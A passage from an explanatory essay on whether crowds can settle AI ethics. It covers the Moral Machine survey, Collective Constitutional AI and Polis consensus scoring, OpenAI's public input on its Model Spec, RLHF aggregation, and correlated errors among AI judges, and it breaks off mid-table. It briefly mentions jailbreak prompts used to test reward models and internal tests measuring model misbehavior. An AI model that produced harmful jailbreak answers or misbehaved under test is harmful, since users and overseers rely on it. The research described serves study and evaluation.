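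Users of the website had little reason to misreport, since no car would act on their answers. Feffer and colleagues also assume that each group can report its weights directly, whereas real users only choose between crashes. Millions of them would have to coordinate. Still, an organized group of motorists might try to misreport if carmakers adopted the rule.

Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative called random dictatorship, in which the car follows the weights of one randomly chosen person. If the car draws a new person for each dilemma, the minority wins 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But each decision is only as reliable as one average person's, so the group loses any accuracy it would have gained from its size.

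### A judgment or a preference?

Moral Machine users answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?", which seems to call for a moral judgment. But Awad and colleagues write that users click on the outcome they find "preferable", and mostly call the results preferences. Users may not have distinguished between what they preferred and what they thought the car should do. Someone might spare the dog because they like dogs, without believing that a car ought to spare it.

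Both men and women tended to spare women, and both older and younger users tended to spare the young, so the answers don't look like simple self-interest. This is some evidence that many users were judging what was right, though they may also have been following a custom such as saving women and children first.

According to Paulo and colleagues, the philosopher John Harris compares the project to settling the shape of the earth by asking people which shape they would like it to have. The comparison works if users only stated preferences. But if they judged what the car ought to do, the project is more like asking people whether they believe the earth is flat, and the jury theorem applies to such a poll if its conditions hold. Paulo and colleagues also reply that the fact that majorities can be wrong doesn't show that they are likely to be, and that studies give little reason to think professional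 philosophers have more reliable moral intuitions than other people.

A judgment also needs a standard of correctness. Noothigattu and colleagues say that their method works without "ground-truth" ethical principles, because the car selects the outcome that society regards as least catastrophic. But they quote Conitzer and colleagues' suggestion that a system built from many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". This is Condorcet's reasoning, and it requires a standard of correctness other than society's opinion, as well as mistakes that differ from person to person.

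In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix objects that researchers who test a car's decisions against the website's data are using a survey as a proxy for moral facts. Such a test measures how closely a decision matches average opinion, not how ethical it is. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar point about the voting system, whose designers say it can make "credible" decisions but don't directly equate these with ethical ones.

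The differences between countries are also hard to interpret without a standard of correctness. In countries with greater economic inequality, users more strongly favored high-status characters over low-status ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may affect people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both inequality and those preferences. A moral realist may then see inequality as a common cause that misleads whole countries. A conventionalist could reply that each country is right by its own norms, but would then need a separate average for each country, because a worldwide average doesn't represent any one community's norms.

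### When equal treatment is an option

All users saw the same kinds of crashes and had the same two options. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this format made people seem to favor discrimination. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other group could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

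Bigman and Gray then asked 843 other Americans the same question with a less attractive third option, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being asked about. The table shows the results for three features.

| Feature | Favored group when people had to choose | Chose "treat equally" | Chose the reworded option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Children, 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
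| Gender | Women, 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Number of lives | More lives, 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In a further study, about 90 percent of participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, over one that also considers personal traits such as age, gender and status.

People who favored women in the first version and equality in the second did not necessarily contradict themselves. They may have thought that gender should not matter and still picked a side when they had to. The Moral Machine resembles a ballot that lacks the option most voters think is correct. The missing option affects every decision in the same way, so adding more users can't average out its effect. The standard error of the effect for age is only 0.0008, but it measures sampling uncertainty, not the effect of the format.

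Bigman and Gray use race as an example, which the website didn't include. If it had forced users to choose between Black and white people, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

### Asking again

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers argue that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing between crashes. If millions had done so, the effect for age would have been close to zero. They also point out that "treat equally" is the only option in the first study that doesn't mention killing. If the same policy were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, fewer people would probably choose it.

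After the rewording, the share who chose equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On the question about people who break the law, equal treatment had been the most common choice, but with the new wording 53.1 percent wanted cars to favor the law-abiding. The participants weren't the same people, so the wording may not be the only cause. But if the leading answer can change so easily, it is hard to regard either result as strong evidence about what is right.

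After a session, users could also move nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter, with the middle position meaning not at all. More than 99 percent of those who saw the sliders, or 585,531 users, moved at least one. Most still favored humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, staying on course and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. It was also the middle for social status, although the same users had clearly favored high-status characters when choosing between crashes.

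This suggests that some of the answers are fairly stable, but the sliders weren't an independent test, because each one started at the position that matched the user's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that users were reluctant to contradict themselves. LaCroix cites Etienne's warning that people's opinions about such dilemmas may change considerably over time.

The Moral Machine researchers acknowledge that the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If a user's preferences are like this, there may be no single probability that the user is right about whether age should count. The probability would depend on how the researchers asked the question, and we would have to decide which wording was right before we could apply the theorem.

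It is also unclear what people meant by equality. Paulo and colleagues distinguish a car that ignores personal features and normally stays on course from one that chooses its victims at random. A random choice between killing one person and killing five would kill the five half the time, which few people seem to want. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group discussions, responds to criticism of forced choices by including a rule that treats all lives equally, which it equates with choosing at random. Other recent work keeps the original format. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores AI models by their distance from the human averages of 2018.

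### The crashes nobody saw

The choice of crashes may also have influenced users. Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that the website shows only dilemmas in which saving more lives seems right, and they describe others in which it doesn't. Most people think it is wrong to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and permissible to let a trolley kill five strangers rather than divert it towards their own four children. Furey and Hill also think it would be immoral to program a car to hit a passenger who wears a seatbelt instead of one who doesn't, even if this saved more lives.

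Furey and Hill's criticism is partly unfair. The website tested something similar to the seatbelt case, and about two thirds of the time users spared people who were crossing legally, so the data reflect more than a wish to save lives. Furey and Hill also say that the project doesn't control for the order of the dilemmas, but according to the supplementary material, the researchers varied the order between sessions. They are right that users never had to choose between strangers and their own family. But they also appeal to a crowd, since they rely on what most philosophers and most other people think about their examples, so their objection is mainly to the questions that the website's users were asked.

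### What are the data for?

The researchers' main defense is that they never meant the data to settle the ethical questions. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they say that popular views are not always right and that nobody should translate the answers directly into policy or program them into cars. They think policymakers should know what the public wants, even if they decide against it, and could use public opinion as a tiebreaker when experts disagree.

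Furey and Hill reply that members of the project built an algorithm that turns public opinion into moral decisions. The defense is therefore better for the survey than for the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues say their work began when they realized the data could be used to automate decisions as well as to understand people.

The rules that a German ethics commission proposed for self-driving cars in 2017 show how policymakers might treat the survey's results. Awad and colleagues report that the commission, like most users, gave human life priority over animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, although users strongly favored the young.

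If the jury theorem made the website's millions of users a better guide than a small commission, it would apply equally to Bigman and Gray's participants, most of whom agreed with the commission when they could choose equal treatment. A policymaker who trusted both majorities would reach the contradictory conclusions that cars should favor children and that they should ignore age.

Public opinion is more useful as a tiebreaker on some questions than on others. The researchers point out that the commission seemed to contradict itself by allowing general programming to reduce the number of injuries while prohibiting offsetting victims against one another. Most people in both surveys wanted to save more lives, so a policymaker could reasonably cite the surveys on this question. Paulo and colleagues would give a majority's view less weight when it is against an identifiable minority. If 70 percent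 of a population is elderly and votes that cars should save the elderly, the size of the majority doesn't make the rule fair to the young.

Awad and colleagues also want policymakers to anticipate a backlash if a car sacrifices a child. This is a prediction about how people will react, so it can be correct even if their moral views are wrong. The two surveys may predict different reactions. When a government publishes a rule, people can compare it with treating everyone equally, as Bigman and Gray's participants did. After a crash, they will know who died and who survived, and may react more like the Moral Machine's users.

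## What do publicly drafted AI constitutions aggregate?

Users of the Moral Machine could choose only between crashes its designers had written. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to both propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic and CIP turned the rules with the broadest support into an AI constitution, a written list of principles for training or steering a language model.

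Anthropic was already training its model Claude on a constitution that its employees had put together, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (October 2023), the company acknowledges that this gives developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step in a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI*. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on, but they could not discuss the statements with one another.

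The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. (The published average of 34 seems to come from dividing the votes by the number of statements.) CIP's moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful or off topic, which left 275 statements. If all the votes were on these 275, each statement had about 139 voters on average, far fewer than the thousand who took part.

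Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups. It places them on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and an algorithm divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the organizers removed invalid participants. The organizers ranked the statements by how well both groups received them. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they worked down the ranking until they had the same number. They combined similar statements and rephrased them as instructions to the model. The finished list has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (Anthropic, 2023) prints both in full.

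Huang and colleagues estimate that about half of the concepts in the two lists overlap. The public's list emphasizes objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often describes good behavior than forbids bad behavior. Some of its principles, such as choosing the most creative response, have no close match in Anthropic's list.

Part of the overlap comes from statements that the organizers supplied, so not all of it is evidence that the public and the company reached the same conclusions independently. The organizers started the process with 21 example statements, called seeds, and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. At least nine seeds, including five of those seven, reached the public constitution, either alone or combined with participants' statements. One of the two principles that Anthropic quotes to illustrate the overlap, on respecting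 human rights, is such a seed, which participants approved but didn't come up with. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference to the final list, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. That may be true of the list as a whole.

### Agreement without the hard questions

Two other seeds contradicted each other. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution contains no principle on the matter.

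The organizers kept the statements on which participants agreed and dropped those that divided them, whereas an ordinary referendum is about a contested question. Participants are probably very competent judges of whether a chatbot should endorse torture, but answering that question doesn't take a thousand people. The process gives no answer to the contested questions, where a reliable crowd would be most useful.

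A chatbot's principles may conflict when a user asks about liberty and the common good, but it still has to respond. One principle favors the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while another favors the least scary response. Participants voted on each statement separately and could not say which should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

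The list also mixes judgments with preferences. "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" is a moral judgment. The principle of choosing the more convenient response looks more like a customer's preference, and choosing the smartest response is hardly a moral matter. The organizers told participants that they wanted the AI to behave in line with the public's values, and Huang and colleagues define success as behavior consistent with "a public's preferences". The mixture does no harm for that purpose, but a jury theorem applies only to the judgments.

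### What the training changed

The organizers trained two fairly small models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same. In this kind of training, a grading model compares two responses to a prompt and chooses the one that better fits a principle. The new model learns from many such choices which responses to favor.

The two models were about equally capable. On a test of general knowledge, the publicly guided model scored 72.3 percent and the other scored 72.4 percent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 percent. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means raters would prefer one model about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant. It is unclear which model did better, because they label the score "harmfulness"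 in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

The clearest difference was in social bias. One test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The publicly guided model did so less in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that public input made a model better by a standard other than the vote. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single pair of models, and many principles in both lists have nothing to do with stereotypes.

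Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans. The publicly guided model resembled every political group less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's rules more closely while sharing fewer of its opinions, though either could be called "representing the public."

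None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate such principles, notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The organizers did find suggestive examples, such as when the models were asked whether the moon landing was fake. The model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

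### Multiplying agreement rates

The ranking that decided which statements survived uses a score called group-aware consensus. For each opinion group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement, and it then multiplies these probabilities:

score = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ,

where *a*₁ is the agreement rate in the first group and *k* is the number of groups. To avoid extreme estimates from a few votes, The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* recommends adding one to the number of people who agree and two to the number of votes. A group that hasn't voted at all then counts as one half.

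The score can reverse a majority's ranking. Suppose that one group contains 80 percent of voters and the other 20 percent, and that they vote on two statements as follows:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree | 20% agree | 76% agree | 0.18 |
| Statement B | 60% agree | 60% agree | 60% agree | 0.36 |

A majority count ranks A first, but group-aware consensus ranks B first. In the 2023 experiment, the lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723. To reach that score, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each, and a statement with unanimous support in one group still needed 72 percent in the other.

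The score may help correct errors that have a common cause within one group. Suppose shared circumstances lead each group to the right verdict on a proposed rule 70 percent of the time, and the two groups' circumstances are independent. If the larger group decides every overall majority vote, the result is also right 70 percent of the time. If organizers instead adopt a rule only when most people in both groups support it, they will adopt 49 percent of the good rules and 9 percent of the bad ones. When half of the proposals are good, about 84 percent of the adopted rules will be good, compared with 70 percent under majority rule. The cut-off of 0.723 was stricter than this double majority, since a statement needed support from well over half of each group.

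The drawback of group-aware consensus is that organizers adopt fewer good rules, 49 percent of them instead of 70. Some of the missing rules may be important, such as a rule that a chatbot shouldn't help landlords reject tenants because of their race. If 95 percent of the larger group supports that rule but only 20 percent of the smaller group, which contains most of the landlords, then the rule scores 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20) and fails. Group-aware consensus gives a prejudiced group the same power to block a rule as a group that has noticed something others missed.

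The gain in accuracy also disappears if the same thing misleads both groups. Polis groups people by how they vote and has no information about their schools, churches or newspapers. All the participants in the 2023 experiment lived in the United States and had recently read about generative AI, so they may have shared mistakes that no grouping would reveal.

### Is the score fair?

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, presents the score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority" rather than as a way to find correct answers. It says that even one small, united group can prevent a statement from scoring highly. This argument relies on a particular idea of fairness. With the groups in the table, one more supporter of statement B in the smaller group raises the statement's score four times as much as one more supporter in the larger group. Huang and colleagues suggest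 that their process was fair because every participant had an equal ability to contribute and vote. Participants did have that equal ability, but their votes did not have equal influence.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far this can go. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement. If the same proportion of each group approves, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, the score rises to about 0.43, although most of the larger group now doesn't support the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it ranks these two cases the other way round.

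The result also depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups. Suppose it splits the larger group in the table into three, and each votes in the same proportions as the original group. Statement A then scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.146, and statement B scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.130. Statement A now leads, although nobody has changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

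Blair and colleagues therefore object to relying on a single division. To score a statement, they propose dividing the participants by whether they approve of each of the other statements, measuring how well the scored statement does on both sides of each division, and averaging the results. They find that these scores are much less sensitive to missing votes, which matters because people on Polis see only some of the statements. In the 2023 experiment, participants cast about 14 percent of the possible votes on the 275 statements. Before it looks for groups, Polis fills such gaps with each statement's average, which makes people seem more alike than they may be.

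### What the organizers decided

A vote can't settle who takes part in it or what is on the ballot. Anthropic published an unusually frank list of the decisions it and CIP made on the crowd's behalf. The table shows those most likely to have affected the constitution.

| Decision | What the organizers did | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Admitted only US adults who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it | People who avoid AI or live elsewhere had no vote |
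| Seed statements | Wrote 21 examples to show what a suitable statement looks like | Participants may have proposed similar rules |
| Moderation | Removed proposals they considered infeasible, such as having the AI report illegal activity | Participants couldn't support these proposals |
| Merging | Turned ten statements about bias and balance into four | An idea that many people proposed got less weight |
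| Length | Matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution | A longer list would have included more disputed rules |
| Wording | Changed "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful" | A minimum standard became something to maximize |
| Training prompts | Reused the prompts for Anthropic's constitution | Some of the public's principles may have had little effect |

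The organizers had practical reasons for most of these decisions. For example, they added the screening questions because people in trials without them were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Anthropic remains unsure about some of the other decisions. It concedes that keeping the duplicates would in one sense have preserved majority opinion better, and it says that reusing the training prompts was probably a mistake.

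The change in wording can alter what a rule requires. Under one principle, the model should choose the least scary response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the publicly guided model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who want a chatbot not to be scary may object to threats against users but not to ghost stories. Huang and colleagues note that people can agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behavior.

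As with the option missing from the Moral Machine, more voters can't correct for these decisions. A million Americans voting on the same 275 statements would have given more precise agreement rates, but they couldn't have approved a proposal that the moderators had removed.

### OpenAI asks about particular answers

OpenAI started from examples instead of principles. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

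OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent agreement shows that people tend to like what the Model Spec recommends, at least as the model interprets it, but it is weaker evidence that the recommendations are right. OpenAI says the model's earlier training used human preference data, which probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may come from a common cause.

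A researcher and a reasoning model each looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted proposals for changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They also considered dangers that a person comparing single responses might overlook, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

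The 2023 experiment aggregated votes by a fixed rule, though people made many decisions before and after applying it. OpenAI's process had no such rule, because the reviewers could reject a change however many participants favored it. Even if every participant were an excellent and independent judge, no jury theorem could establish how likely the revised Model Spec was to be right, because that would also depend on the reviewers. The process is closer to a public consultation, where officials read what people have written and then decide.

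The reviewers may have good reasons to overrule the crowd. Someone who is happy to receive a persuasive political message may not have considered what happens when millions of people receive one. But this reasoning assumes that the company's experts judge better than the participants, and Estlund would ask what entitles the experts to decide.

### Consultations since then

Both companies continue to ask people for their views but still write the rules themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes the new document as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behavior. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists a study, published in March 2026, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. That is about 80 times the number of people who took part in 2023, but these were users who accepted an invitation,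 and they didn't vote on any principles.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a different kind of consultation, with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these conversations might inform the constitution. It says it is looking for careful thinking about how good character forms, and doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. A participant told *Scientific American* that everybody at one meeting was very interested in listening, but there was also a question of what to do with the information.

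One idea from these meetings shows how input can be useful without a vote, since the idea's value doesn't depend on how many participants agreed with it. Some scholars had discussed how a mentor can serve as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returned a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and found markedly lower rates of misbehavior on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the drop comes from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

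OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before its 2025 survey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care for the people whom a model's actions affect, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the document and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct its models within them.

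Public bodies have used similar platforms for their own decisions. Blair and colleagues report that Taiwan used Polis to inform its national policy on ridesharing, and that the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya. Both platforms are designed to find statements that people with opposing views can accept. Such statements are valuable in a peace process whether or not they are true.

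### Truth, legitimacy or representation?

The companies' consultations differ in what the organizers claim for them.

| Consultation | Who took part | Who decided | What the organizers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | The voters, within limits that the organizers set | A fairer process that reflects some of Americans' values |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI's reviewers | Greater legitimacy and a wider range of views |
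| Anthropic's user study, published 2026 | Nearly 81,000 users of Claude | No vote or decision | A better understanding of users' hopes and fears |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Invited scholars, clergy and others | Anthropic | Insight into good character |

None of the organizers claims that a large group is likely to find the moral truth. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than try to identify the true moral theory. They also avoid saying that their participants express the will of the American public. Anthropic's dialogues come closest to a search for truth, but they rely on the participants' knowledge and experience, not on how many people take part.

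These modest claims avoid most objections to the jury theorem. But choosing 75 of the statements at random would also have been fair, like Estlund's coin toss. Someone defending a vote has to argue either that votes carry some information about which rules are good, as epistemic proceduralism requires, or that people should have some control over the systems they use.

CIP defends public input mainly in the second way. It argues that if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale, it is crucial for the public to have a say in how models behave. This argument doesn't depend on the public being right. But it applies to everyone whose life AI will shape, and the 2023 experiment excluded people in other countries and those who had never read about chatbots.

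*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the training of AI models with legal reasoning, is more critical. It welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. This is not quite accurate, since 60 percent of participants could not have added a principle against the wishes of the rest. Still, group-aware consensus protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough for the algorithm to detect. If 10 percent of each group strongly object to a rule and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the rule passes easily. Members of a small religion might vote like their neighbors on almost everything and still seriously object to one principle. Polis would spread them across the larger groups, and their objection would count as a few scattered votes.

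## Do human raters or groups of AI models form a moral jury?

Developers also shape a language model's behavior by asking people to compare particular answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and the language model is then trained to be more likely to produce high-scoring ones. If the prompt raises a moral question, the raters are in effect voting on the answer.

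### Disagreement as noise

The usual reward model relies on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 percent if A's score is higher by 2.

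Each response has a single score for all raters, so the formula treats any preference for the lower-scoring response as a random error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. This is very close to Condorcet's assumption, except that the raters are looking for a correct ranking instead of a single correct answer.

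The training can't check whether raters are better than chance, because it infers the responses' scores from the raters' choices. If most raters share a prejudice, responses that express it will get high scores.

### Raters with different values

Suppose a user asks what to do about a friend who shoplifts. Response A advises reporting the friend, B advises talking to the friend first, and C advises doing nothing. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Every rater reports their preferences accurately, and a majority prefers A to each of the other two.

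Training on these raters' comparisons nevertheless gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such training ranks responses by their Borda count, which here amounts to the average share of comparisons that a response wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can score each response separately. A wins 55 percent of its comparisons against each of the other two responses, so its average is 55 percent. B wins 45 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 72.5 percent. C's average is 22.5 percent.

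Training raises a response's score when the formula predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when the formula predicts too many. Training stops when every response's predicted average equals its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual averages. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Zermelo.

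In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The averages are right, but the predictions for individual pairs are not:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

If disagreement were the noise the formula describes, the majority in each pair would prefer the response with the higher score, and majority rule and the Borda count would give the same ranking. The choice between the two methods matters because the raters hold different values. If reporting the friend is right and raters judge independently, a large jury voting between A and B would almost certainly choose correctly, but the training would favor the wrong response. The majority is wrong if talking to the friend is right, and in that case the training gives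 the correct answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under a mild technical condition, the scores rank responses by how much raters value them on average if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That assumption is plausible when the deviations come from tiredness or carelessness, but less so when they come from moral disagreement, because the same conviction affects a person's view of many responses at once.

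One could still defend B as a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over ones backed by a narrow majority. They also mention the usual criticism that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

However, when the Borda count is used to settle disagreements, it is sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. A would have scored higher than B if raters had compared only those two, but B overtakes A because the comparison includes C, which everyone considers worse than B. Supporters of A could also make it win by pretending to like B least. If they all chose C over B, A's average would stay at 55 percent, while B's would fall to 45 percent and C's would rise to 50 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences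 in this way.

Developers can change the result without collecting new votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote, so A would come first.

### Raters who answer different questions

Raters sometimes disagree because they are applying different criteria. In a dataset Anthropic published, raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the model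 trained only on helpfulness and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

This is the same problem as in Wolff's example of mixed motives, and the combined scores are not a reliable answer to either of the questions the raters faced. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or use different criteria. When the better of their two versions scored each response by the low end of its range, it ranked harmful answers higher only 13.4 percent of the time, and it judged helpfulness as accurately as before.

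### Borrowing from voting theory

Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, to decide who should give feedback, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it. Most of the later work that Halpern and colleagues survey concerns the last two questions.

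A comparison between two answers doesn't show how strongly a rater prefers one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to omit the grant, even though this is only slightly more convenient for most users and greatly harms a few. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per rater, a population that hardly cares can look the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

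The number of similar responses can also affect the scores, and language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and a program may classify two replies as similar when they differ only in the word "not" and so give opposite moral advice.

A more surprising failure can occur because, in practice, a reward model can't score each response separately and has to use the same limited set of features for all of them. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. A jury theorem therefore gives no assurance about such a procedure, however competent and independent the raters are.

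Nash learning from human feedback looks for a language model whose responses would win at least half of their comparisons, on average, with those of any other model, without assigning scores to responses. In the shoplifting example, this model would always give response A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model gives each response some of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a result from Gölz and colleagues, who compare methods by how far average satisfaction could fall short of the best possible. When raters nearly always choose the response they value more, the worst case for Bradley-Terry training is at least about twice as bad as that for Nash learning.

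These results are about satisfying raters, and none of them makes a moral mistake less likely. Nash learning's mixture may be a fair compromise between three groups of raters. But if only one of the three responses is right, users with the same moral problem will get different advice, some of it wrong.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models can also act as raters, and researchers often combine several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out, which requires the models to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models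 from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore add less to a panel than their accuracy suggests.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number of voters to nine models from seven developers. Most tasks were about language, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer usually counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On the main task, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. An unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

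*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem in a field closer to ethics. When several of its fifteen models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The table compares the accuracy of each panel's majority with that of its most accurate member. The last column gives Kohli's estimate of how accurate the majority would be if the models erred independently.

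| Task | Models | Majority | Best single model | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
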